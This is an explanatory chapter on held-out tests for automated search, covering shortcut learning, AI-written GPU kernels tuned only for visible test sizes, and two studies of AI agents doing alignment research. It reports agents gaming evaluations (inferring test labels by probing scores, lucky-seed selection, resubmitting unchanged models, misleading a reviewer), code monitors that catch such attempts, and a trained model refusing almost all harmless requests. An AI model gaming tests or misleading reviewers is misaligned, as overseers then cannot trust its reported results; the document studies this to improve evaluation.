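In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned positions instead of shapes.

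A random split would have exposed a network that had memorised individual pictures, because such a network would have failed on new ones. But the position rule holds for every picture in the dataset, so no random subset, however large, contains a counterexample. The true risk R(h), like the earlier bounds on overfitting, applies to only one source of data, and the star-and-moon network has a risk near 0 on one source and near 0.5 on another.

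Keeping strategies short does not protect against overfitting here, although it helped against adaptive overfitting in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example using strings of up to four binary digits, where only 01 and 0011 count as positive. The intended rule might be "some zeros, then equally many ones", but a list of the two positive strings can be shorter to write down. That list classifies every string of up to four digits correctly but gets 000111 wrong.

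Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that could identify which hospital had taken an X-ray, for instance from a metal token in the image. It combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital to make its predictions. This works for new patients from the same hospitals, but the classifier did surprisingly badly at new hospitals.

### Hidden problem sizes in Metal-Sci

The best evidence on search loops comes from kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on a graphics processor (GPU). Gallego (2026), in *Metal-Sci*, asked Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to speed up ten kernels, most of them for scientific computing, on an Apple M1 Pro chip. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each task has three visible configurations, usually problem sizes, and one hidden one. The search is a simple evolutionary loop with one parent and one offspring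 per round:

1. The model reads the task description, the best kernel so far and the results of the last attempt.
2. It writes a new kernel.
3. A test program runs the kernel on the visible configurations, checks the output and measures the speed.
4. If the new kernel has a higher score than the best so far, it becomes the parent for the next round.
5. After 10 to 25 rounds, the test program runs the final kernel on the hidden configuration. The model never sees this result.

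Let f(k, c) be the speed of kernel k on configuration c, as a fraction of the most the hardware could achieve. With visible configurations c₁, c₂ and c₃ and hidden configuration c*,

search score: S(k) = [f(k, c₁) × f(k, c₂) × f(k, c₃)]^(1/3), or 0 if any output is wrong

hidden score: G(k) = f(k, c*), or 0 if the output is wrong

Dividing each score by that of the original kernel gives the speed-up on visible and hidden configurations.

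The clearest failure was a kernel for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. The task is to transform a cube of numbers, one line of N numbers at a time. The direct method takes N multiplications per output, one for each input. The fast Fourier transform reuses intermediate results and needs only log₂N steps per output.

The visible cubes had sides of 32, 64 and 128. GPT-5.5 wrote a tuned routine for each of these sizes, and its kernel was 2.95 times as fast as the original on them. For any other size, the kernel used the direct method. The hidden cube had a side of 256, so each output took 256 multiplications instead of 8 steps, or about 32 times the arithmetic. The kernel ran at 0.23 times the original speed, taking more than four times as long. The slowdown was less than 32-fold probably because the original spends much of its time moving data.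 The Opus and Gemini kernels were only 3% and 19% faster than the original on the visible cubes, but 12% and 20% faster on the hidden one.

Testing on cubes of the same three sizes, filled with new numbers, would be equivalent to a random split and would not have exposed the problem.

Another kernel draws random samples from a probability distribution in d dimensions. The visible configurations set d to 8, 16 and 32, and the hidden test set it to 24. Opus wrote special code for 8 and 16 and sent every other value to the code for 32. Its kernel was 10.6 times as fast as the original on the visible configurations, but it sampled from the wrong distribution when d was 24. GPT-5.5 had included a case for 24 without being told about it, along with general code for other values, and its kernel was 18.6 times as fast as the original on the hidden test.

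### Sixteen failures in 53 wins

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) added 12 cryptographic tasks and pooled the results. The three models produced 53 wins, meaning kernels at least 5% faster than the original on the visible configurations. Of these, 37 were also correct and at least 5% faster on the hidden configuration, and the other 16 (30%) were not. With so few wins, the uncertainty in that 30% from chance alone spans roughly 20% to 44%. No prompt encouraged the models to exploit the test, and the cryptographic task descriptions required kernels that work for any parameters.

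Gallego describes four ways in which a win can mislead, plus harmless cases. The speeds in the table are relative to the original kernel.

| What went wrong | Failures | Example | Visible speed | Hidden speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected code: the agent tuned only what the visible configurations use | 9 | Opus, sumcheck | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Broken code: a path that only the hidden configuration uses gives wrong answers | 2 | Gemini, LogUp | 36.5 | Wrong output |
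| Disclosed test: the agent wrote code for a hidden configuration named in the task description | 0 (4 passes) | GPT-5.5, Kyber | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| Overfitted strategy: the method suits the statistics of the visible data | 3 | Gemini, bucket sorting | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Benign: the hidden configuration leaves no room for improvement | 2 | Opus, wave equation | 1.26 | 1.00 |

Sumcheck is a step in some cryptographic proofs that multiplies d functions together. Every visible configuration had d = 2, and Opus wrote a fast path for what it called "the benchmark case". The hidden configuration had d = 3 and ran code that the search gave Opus no reason to improve.

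For LogUp, another proof technique, Gemini wrote separate code for a number system that the visible configurations never used, and got one constant in that code slightly wrong. GPT-5.5 used the right constant, and its kernel was 27.2 times as fast as the original on the hidden test.

Gemini's bucket-sorting kernel had no special cases, but its method depended on items being spread evenly over the buckets, as they were in the visible data. In the hidden data, about 38% of the items fell into one bucket, which a single thread had to process alone. Opus's kernel for the same task fell from 8.36 to 1.18 times the original speed. It still counts as a success because it is 18% faster than the original and the threshold is 5%, although most of the gain disappeared.

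Gallego classes the neglected and broken code as gamed, which gives 11 gamed failures, 3 overfit and 2 benign. The boundaries between these categories are uncertain. One of the "gamed" kernels contains no special case. Opus rewrote a multiplication routine that each thread uses three times in the visible configurations and 15 times in the hidden one. In the hidden configuration, the kernel ran out of fast storage and fell to 0.34 times the original speed. Opus never mentioned the hidden mode in its reasoning, so this looks more like overfitting. A language model assigned the grades, and a second model that did not see those grades also called this case overfitting. Under the second model's grades, the split would be 9 gamed, 3 overfit and 4 benign.

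### Do the design rules hold up?

Gallego draws six rules for hidden tests from these failures:

- Check the task description for anything that reveals the hidden test.
- Vary the hidden test along a dimension whose values the agent can't list in advance.
- Don't count on written prohibitions to prevent special cases.
- Don't count on reading the code to find them.
- Measure performance on the hidden configuration as well as correctness.
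- Report the cause of each failure, not just the failure rate.

There is good evidence for checking task descriptions, but it comes more from the kernels' code than from their speeds. Three of the 12 cryptographic descriptions revealed the hidden configuration by mistake. Gallego re-ran those tasks with and without the revealing details. With the details, four of nine kernels had special code for the hidden configuration, and none of this special code appeared without them. But kernels passed the hidden test in seven of nine runs with the details and eight of nine without.

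On Kyber, an encryption standard, GPT-5.5's speed on the hidden test fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original without the leaked details. Gallego treats this as a failure that the leak had concealed. But removing the details raised Gemini's speed from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus went from wrong answers to 2.29. Opus and Gemini had both passed in the earlier runs, which also included the details. Results vary so much between runs that one pair of speeds is weak evidence that the leak concealed a failure.

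The rule about dimensions that an agent can't list has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose a kernel has special code for L values of a parameter, and the tester draws the hidden value at random, with no value having a probability above μ. Then

Pr(the kernel has special code for the hidden value) ≤ L × μ

Kyber and related standards use only a handful of moduli (a modulus is the number at which their arithmetic wraps around), so a few special cases cover them all. If the hidden value is one of 100,000 equally likely problem sizes, 20 special cases have at most a 0.02% chance of including it. This holds only if the agent writes them before it learns the value, so it doesn't apply to the visible configurations. Gallego proves a related bound on average scores. As Gallego notes, its main limit is that it covers only code that recognises individual values. It doesn't cover a branch for "all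 sizes below 200", which handles many values at once, or the bucket-sorting kernels, which didn't look at any parameter.

Tests at hidden sizes of 192 and 1,536 caught two GPT-5.5 kernels with special code for powers of two. A predictable value can also reveal a problem. For the Fourier transform, 256 was the obvious next size, and testing it still exposed the slow path. But a pass on a predictable value is weaker evidence, because the agent may have prepared for it, as GPT-5.5 did for d = 24.

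The rule has an exception when the claim covers only a short list of values. The tester can then measure all of them, so it doesn't matter whether the agent listed them too. For example, a tester can justify the claim that a kernel is fast on every standard modulus by timing it on each one.

A held-out test needs to measure performance as well as correctness. Eight of the nine kernels with neglected code gave correct answers on the hidden configuration but ran slower than the original, so a correctness check alone would have passed them.

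*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden tests to KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks whose standard tests use random inputs between 0 and 1. The hidden tests use larger, smaller and negative inputs, so they can catch kernels that are correct only on the standard ones. For example, one task is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5's kernel returned its input unchanged, which is correct when nothing is negative, and appeared to be 374 times as fast. On the 100 single-operation tasks, the hidden tests cut GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17. However, the benchmark still measured speed only on the original inputs, so a kernel with a fast path for those and a slow, correct path for the rest would keep its score.

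Speed measurements are noisy, though. In *Metal-Sci*, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 improved a kernel for the heat equation, so both runs ended with the original. On the hidden test, that unchanged kernel measured 0.86 and 0.82 times its own speed. Noise of this size can't explain a fall from 8.14 to 0.90, but it could explain one from 1.13 to 0.94, which Gallego graded as overfitting. The cryptographic measurements were mostly far steadier. A tester should first time the original against itself to see how large a difference noise alone can produce.

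The other rules have less evidence behind them. Gallego concludes from the sumcheck task that prohibitions don't help. The task description banned fixing parameters at compile time, and Opus's kernel complied by reading d at run time and then branching on it. But there were no runs without the ban for comparison. In BaitBench, an explicit rule against shortcuts lowered their rate by about 6 points, so such a rule may help a little. Searching the code for branches can reveal explicit special cases, but not a routine that runs out of storage.

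Finding the cause of a failure often takes more tests, because many hidden configurations changed two things at once. The hidden sumcheck configuration changed both d and the number system. When Gallego repeated that search, Opus wrote a kernel that handled any d, but it was again slower than the original on the hidden test. Tests that varied the two separately showed speed-ups of 3.7 to 11 times with the number system used in the search and 0.85 to 1.17 times with the hidden test's, so the change of number system caused the failure.

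### When the test is too far from the claim

A sound method can fail a test that has little to do with its purpose. Opus's wave-equation kernel failed because the original kernel already ran at nearly the hardware's full speed on the hidden grid. The tester could have seen this beforehand by comparing the original's speed on that grid with the hardware's limit.

Geirhos and colleagues say that a good out-of-distribution test must differ clearly from the training data and have a well-defined right answer. White noise fails as a test for an image classifier because it has no correct label, even though it differs from the training images. They also recommend tests on which most current models struggle. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to drive research, but it is a bad way to judge one candidate, since a tester who picks a test because methods fail it will reject some good methods.

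How far a held-out test should differ from the search data depends on what the producer claims. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes a language for specifying kernels, in which a kernel must give correct results for every input shape it is declared to support. Hidden test shapes should therefore come from that range. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, similarly object that KernelBench is unsuitable for finding general-purpose kernels because it uses a single input configuration per task. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the shapes fixed, because tuning a kernel for a known shape is ordinary engineering. These positions are compatible, since a company that always runs one shape needs a kernel for that shape, while a library needs one for all the shapes its users might try.

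The same applies to the ticket classifier from earlier sections:

| Claim | Suitable held-out test | Too close | Too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will work on our tickets next month | The latest month | A random sample of all months | Another company's tickets |
| It will work for customers we don't have yet | All tickets from some customers | New tickets from the same customers | Tickets in another language |
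| It will work at other companies | Several other companies | New customers of our company | Messages that aren't support requests |

These claims refine the five strengths of claim set out at the start, and a producer should state which one applies before the hidden test runs. If the method fails the test, the producer can still make a narrower claim. GPT-5.5's Fourier transform is an improvement for anyone who only uses cubes with sides of 32, 64 or 128. Others could keep its three fast routines and use the original kernel for other sizes. But a producer who narrows a claim to the customers or datasets where the method happened to do well is selecting a lucky result again, and needs fresh data to support the narrower claim.

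### One hidden dataset is a single draw

Adding items to a hidden dataset gives a more precise estimate for that dataset, but not for others. Suppose a method's true accuracy varies between datasets with a standard deviation of τ. If a tester draws m datasets at random from those the claim covers, with n items each, the standard error of the average accuracy is

√( τ²/m + s²/(m × n) )

where s is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong answer, about 46 points at 70% accuracy. Let τ be 4 points. One dataset of 1,000 items gives a standard error of 4.3 points, and increasing it to 16,000 items only lowers this to 4.0. Sixteen datasets of 1,000 items each bring it down to 1.1.

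Datasets also differ in whether they expose shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions by selecting a phrase from a passage. Known shortcuts include picking a phrase close to words from the question. The researchers ranked the models by how little they relied on such shortcuts and by their accuracy on various datasets, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

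Held-out questions from the models' own training dataset gave a correlation of 0.70. Three outside datasets gave somewhat higher correlations, but SearchQA gave 0.25 and NaturalQuestions 0.09. Using NaturalQuestions as the only hidden test would have revealed less about shortcuts than an ordinary random split. Štefánik and colleagues attribute the low correlations partly to shortcuts that the datasets share. That can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was the best dataset for exposing shortcuts even though models trained on it relied on them heavily.

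Testing on a single hidden configuration is just as risky for kernels. *How well does graph superoptimization transfer?* (2026) describes an automatic search for faster kernels on Huawei's Ascend chips. In one set of tests, the resulting kernels were 19% to 40% slower than hand-written ones at some sizes and 44% to 88% faster at others, so a test at one hidden size could have shown them to be either slower or faster.

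*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead tested its result on many configurations. An agent at the chip company NVIDIA spent seven days speeding up attention, the central operation in most language models. The search used eight configurations, and the final test used 80 combinations of batch size, sequence length and mask (whether each position can use later ones). The agent's kernel was faster than NVIDIA's own library on 68 of the 80 and faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading open-source kernel, on 74. Because the 80 include the eight from the search, at least 60 of the wins over NVIDIA's library and 66 of those over FlashAttention-4 were on new configurations. But every sequence length in the test was a power of two, as in the search, so the test could not have detected a kernel that was slow at all other lengths.

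## What happened when automated alignment researchers faced held-out tests?

*Metal-Sci* and *AVO* tested kernels on configurations that the agents had not searched on, but each kernel still did the same job. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two studies on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. They took training methods that agents had found and tested them on new subjects, larger models and, in one case, a production model. In the April study, the agents could check their scores on the test set as often as they liked. In the August study, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents and did not use another test to make any decisions.

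### Learning from a weak teacher

In the April study, Wen and colleagues gave the agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. The set-up stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. On two other datasets, it had to judge whether a solution to a maths or programming problem was correct.

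Success was measured as performance gap recovered, or PGR. EleutherAI, a research group that has studied the same problem, writes it as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

where "weak" is the teacher's performance on the test set, "ceiling" is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels, and "student" is its performance after training with the method under test. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0. PGR also magnifies small differences. In this example, one percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.05.

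Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each worked in its own workspace, which did not contain the correct labels, and sent its predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents shared findings and code, and each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, their best method scored 0.97.

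The vague suggestions improved the agents' results. In a run without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human-tuned methods, but this was well short of 0.97.

### Where the winning idea worked

The 0.97 comes from the chat data the agents had searched on. To see whether the method behind it worked elsewhere, Wen and colleagues applied that method to the maths and coding data. They allowed themselves to retune its settings but not to add or remove components.

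The winning idea scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score is about half the original score, but still double that of the best human-tuned method. Another of the agents' top ideas scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code than for maths.

The maths result is the best evidence that the agents had found something real, because fitting the chat test set would not produce a high score on maths problems. But the result came from a retuned version, so it supports the idea rather than the exact program that scored 0.97.

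### A different idea on a production model

The idea that Wen and colleagues tried on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, was not the winner. It had scored 0.78 on the chat data. It treats each of the teacher's labels as a noisy reading of the true answer and corrects it with the strong model's own opinion:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
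2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example.
3. Combine the two by Bayes' rule into a probability for each label, and train the student on these probabilities.
4. Repeat the estimate twice, with the student's predictions as extra evidence.

Suppose the teacher labels answer A as better. It does this 80% of the time when A really is better and 30% of the time when B is. If the strong model gives A only a 20% chance, the combined probability is

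0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.4

and the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model has no opinion and gives A 50%, the result is 0.73 and the teacher's label stands. The method can therefore correct mistakes only where the strong model leans clearly one way.

It rarely did on the production data, and Wen and colleagues blame this for the gain of only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they had it choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first. Another possible explanation they give is that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were found on.

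Anthropic describes this trial as a test of the agents' "most effective method", but according to the technical report it tested the 0.78 idea. Wen and colleagues report no production trial of the winning idea, so the disappointing half-point isn't direct evidence against it. The good maths result likewise doesn't support the idea tested in production.

### The shortcuts

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

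- Dataset patterns. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and had the student always choose it. On code, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those groups were more often right.
- Lucky seeds. Some agents trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random seed, kept the best-scoring copy, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.
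- Inferred labels. By changing individual predictions and watching whether the returned score rose, agents recovered the correct answers to the test items they were least sure of.
- Bypassing the teacher. On code, agents wrote and ran tests to find out which solutions worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.

Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught using shortcuts. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to patch the environment.

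A held-out test on new programming problems would not expose this method, since running the code would work on those problems too. The method still fails, because the aim was to learn how to train a model when nobody can check the answers, and running the code checks them. A tester can rule it out only by deciding beforehand what a candidate method may use.

### Why the test set stopped being a test

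The agents had unlimited submissions and used the scores to decide what to try next. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this made their test set a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many validation scores. Selection must have inflated it somewhat, but the published results aren't enough to calculate by how much.

Limiting submissions stopped the shortcuts only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully but took the same shortcuts, which need little feedback. A single score is enough to confirm that the most common answer is usually right, and an agent can find the label for a piece of code by running it, without any score. A cap mainly limits adaptive overfitting, but the shortcuts relied on patterns that held throughout the data.

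Each test set also had an out-of-distribution part, meaning data that deliberately differed from the training data. The extra maths problems came from a different competition, and the extra coding problems were harder. Methods that exploited dataset patterns passed these tests too. In any competition, the most common answer will usually be right as long as the models that wrote the solutions agree on right answers more often than on any one wrong answer. If the same models wrote the solutions to easy and hard programming problems, an agent can still recognise which model is the better programmer. The researchers had changed the problems but probably not the process that produced the patterns. The agents also received scores that included the out-of-distribution part, so even if the difference had been well chosen, they would have been searching for methods that scored well on it.

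Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several datasets at once and then testing the result on entirely new ones. The August study did both.

### The August redesign

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, the agents had to train small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to misbehave less. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, or alignment failures, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Every attempt went through the same steps:

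1. The agent reads a shared survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, and chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper that describes the method and why it should work. The system freezes this text before anyone has a result.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data, or training data written by the agent itself or by any model larger than the target. Another monitor rejects code that doesn't match the paper.
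4. The approved program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. If the agent edits the code, it needs a new approval.
5. A separate evaluator tests the trained model on three to five visible benchmarks and returns only overall scores.

The agents knew the names of the visible benchmarks but never saw the test items. They also submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions. This setup blocked several of the April shortcuts, since an agent could no longer change one prediction to learn the correct label for that item or run the code in a test question.

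The frozen paper prevents an agent from inventing a justification after seeing which method scored well, and it gives a human reader a description that matches the code. It does not rule out that the best of many methods scored well by luck.

Chen and colleagues overstate when they write that an agent which never sees the test items "cannot overfit a benchmark", because the score-combining attack in Blum and Hardt's work needs only scores. The agents here couldn't easily carry out that attack, since they couldn't control individual predictions, but they still chose among about 150 methods by comparing the methods' scores on the same items.

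### One score from several benchmarks

For each visible benchmark, the evaluator computes how much of the distance to a perfect score the method has covered:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the target model's score before training. This has the same form as PGR, with the untrained model in place of the weak teacher and perfection as the ceiling. The agents then climb the geometric mean of these fractions, which for m benchmarks is

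G = (closed₁ × closed₂ × … × closedₘ)^(1/m), or 0 if any fraction is zero or negative

Suppose the baselines on three benchmarks are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70, and an agent has two methods to choose from.

| | Scores after training | Fractions closed | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.94, 0.55, 0.73 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Method B | 0.58, 0.65, 0.79 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

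Method A nearly solves one benchmark and hardly affects the others. It would have the higher ordinary mean, but method B has the higher geometric mean. If A's score on the third benchmark fell to 0.70 or below, its total would be zero. An agent therefore can't make up for a neglected benchmark by doing very well on another.

But this makes the total very sensitive to noise on the weakest benchmark. The benchmarks had about 200 items on average. With 200 items, three fewer correct answers on the third benchmark would lower method A's score there from 0.73 to 0.715 and its total from 0.21 to 0.17. Such swings give an agent a reason to rerun the same method in the hope of a higher score.

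### One test for choosing and another for judging

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw or knew by name. Chen and colleagues required it to involve the same mechanism as the visible benchmarks, because a fix for lying under pressure may not stop a model from lying when a user tells it to. It also had to come from a different domain or use new scenarios. Some held-out benchmarks differed more from the visible ones than others. For power seeking, the held-out items were unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already trying to improve on, while for prompt injection the model had to act as an agent with tools.

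To test whether the search had found a method that generalises, the researchers took the top method on the visible leaderboard and scored it on the held-out benchmark. The held-out scores had played no part in choosing that method, so this was a clean test.

They then picked one method per failure for the more expensive tests, choosing the one with the highest held-out score from the leading methods on each leaderboard. As they point out, this made the held-out benchmark a validation set for that choice. The selection bias should be small if they chose among only three methods, as they describe doing for seven of the failures. With three equally good and unrelated methods, the highest score overstates the chosen method's true performance by about 0.85 standard errors on average, or roughly 3 points on 200 items.

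The results therefore had to be judged on a test that had not influenced any choices, which in the main experiments was Petri. In a Petri audit, an auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the target model for one, three or five turns, trying to provoke the misbehaviour. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, so a blind spot in that model could affect every audit.

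### What the agents achieved

The table gives the best method's score on the visible benchmarks, how the held-out benchmark differed from them, and the size of the larger model on which the researchers reran the selected method.

| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Gap closed, visible benchmarks | What was new in the held-out benchmark | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games | 2× |
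| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | Different reasons to deceive | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | Work as an agent with tools | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% | Unseen kind of disguise | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | Two-person scenes, other occupations | 2× |
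| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information improperly | 57% | Another privacy regulation | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for an advantage | 41% | Unseen games | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
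| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | New dataset, repeated pushback | 2× |

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no real effect, the chance of ten wins out of ten would be about 1 in 1,000. But beating an untrained model is a weak test, and the percentages in the table are for the visible benchmarks only.

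The selected methods also kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Some of these models came from a different developer, which makes this stronger evidence of generalisation than a change in size alone would be. However, the researchers measured this on the benchmark they had used to select the methods, so Petri is again the cleaner test.

When tested with Petri, the trained models were safer than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length, as were the larger trained models. In three-turn conversations, training lowered the deception score from 7.5 to 5.7 and the prompt injection score from 8.7 to 2.1. The deceptive model was still fairly deceptive after training, even though the method had closed 82% of the gap on the visible benchmarks.

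For these two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard. On deception, a method near the middle scored 5.4, slightly better than the winner's 5.7, though the difference was within the noise. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The winners therefore did little or no better than the middle methods on the independent test. Chen and colleagues suggest that further optimising against the visible benchmarks may have had no more benefit to give, that such small models may not be able to get much safer in 30 minutes of training, or that progress continued too slowly to detect by auditing four methods per failure. Selection bias is another plausible explanation.

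### Climbing a single benchmark

To check whether several benchmarks were necessary, the researchers gave one team of agents only one prompt injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the two others that agents normally saw. It made the model slightly worse on one and hardly changed it on the other.

Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that raising the score on a single benchmark doesn't reliably produce a general method, but one result in their chart complicates this. The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the held-out benchmark, so someone who tested it only there would have seen almost no loss and passed it, although it had failed on two other benchmarks.

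The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimising for a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. But when the researchers scored each team's winning method on three measures the team had not optimised for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. For each winning method, one measure improved and two got worse.

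A model can also score well on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. On one such benchmark, the methods the researchers rejected for excessive refusal had closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the methods they accepted. In the most extreme case, a trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

### A gate that misses ten-point losses

A method could also reduce misbehaviour by making the model less capable. The researchers therefore tested every trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 arithmetic problems and 200 tasks that required following precise instructions. They disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

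This rule is lenient. At 70% accuracy on 200 items, each interval extends about 6.4 points above and below the score, so the intervals separate only when the drop exceeds about 12.7 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points, and acknowledge that passing the gate rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

Instruction-following scores fell with the reported method for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain all ten, even though some of the runs shared a baseline measurement. Anthropic still describes the fixes as improving the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". A retitled version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), uses the more accurate phrase "largely preserving".

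A better gate would compare the two models item by item, since both answer the same questions. If their results differ on 20% of 200 items, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.2/200), or 3.2 points, so the gate could detect a drop of just over 6 points. Several of the reported methods would probably have failed this test.

Search also tends to push candidates up to the limit a check allows. In a larger experiment, 12 agents spent a week on a model with 72 billion parameters. Their winning method passed the check for excessive refusal by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. The 12 rejected submissions that outscored it had all failed that check. When a search keeps the highest-scoring candidate that passes, it favours candidates whose side effects are just below the limit or that the check happened to underestimate.

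### Flagged methods and human rivals

After the runs, a monitor read the record of each of the 1,601 methods, including the agent's reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%) as attempts to cheat. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these behaviours. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

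The true rate could be higher, because nobody knows how many attempts the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, since such plans still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's reasoning. The rule against resubmission also has a limited effect on luck. An agent can submit 20 slight variants of one method without breaking the rule, and this gives it almost as many chances at a lucky score as submitting the same model 20 times.

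For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The conditions of the comparison favoured the agents. The human researchers couldn't see a score, fix a mistake or try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Both sides were also scored on the visible benchmarks, which the agents had been optimising against. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either failed the capability gate or scored zero, and one round of feedback might have fixed some of them. Chen and colleagues present the result as a case for letting agents search and people refine what the agents find, rather than as a direct comparison.

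### What the redesign can and cannot establish

The August methods passed more demanding tests than the April ones, but this doesn't prove that the redesign made agents' discoveries more general. The April agents ran on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and worked on a different problem, with different target models and rules about data. Noticeably reducing sycophancy in a small model may be easier than recovering a strong model's abilities from bad labels. To isolate the effect of the rules, someone would have to run the same agents on the same task under both sets of rules.

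The single-benchmark experiments come closest to such a comparison, and they support climbing several benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues ran no similar comparison for the frozen papers, code approval or hidden benchmark, but these measures make the result easier to believe. When a method beats the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents couldn't reach, and again in an audit that influenced no choice, neither selection bias nor inferred labels is a good explanation for the improvement.

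An audit no longer provides that protection if it becomes the target of optimisation. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its Petri score. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best method had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The result is promising, but the 65% is a validation score, and the experiment had no held-out test to check it against.

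Both studies also depended on results that could be scored. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research can't be scored this way, because people can't reliably judge whether the work is right, and that agents' errors there could be systematic and go undetected. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such research. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a model would often go through before release.

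## What makes a baseline frozen and fair?

An improvement is the difference between two scores, so an error in the baseline's score distorts it as much as an error in the candidate's, even on a held-out test. In Anthropic's August study, the human researchers' baseline score was probably too low, because only the agents could try again.

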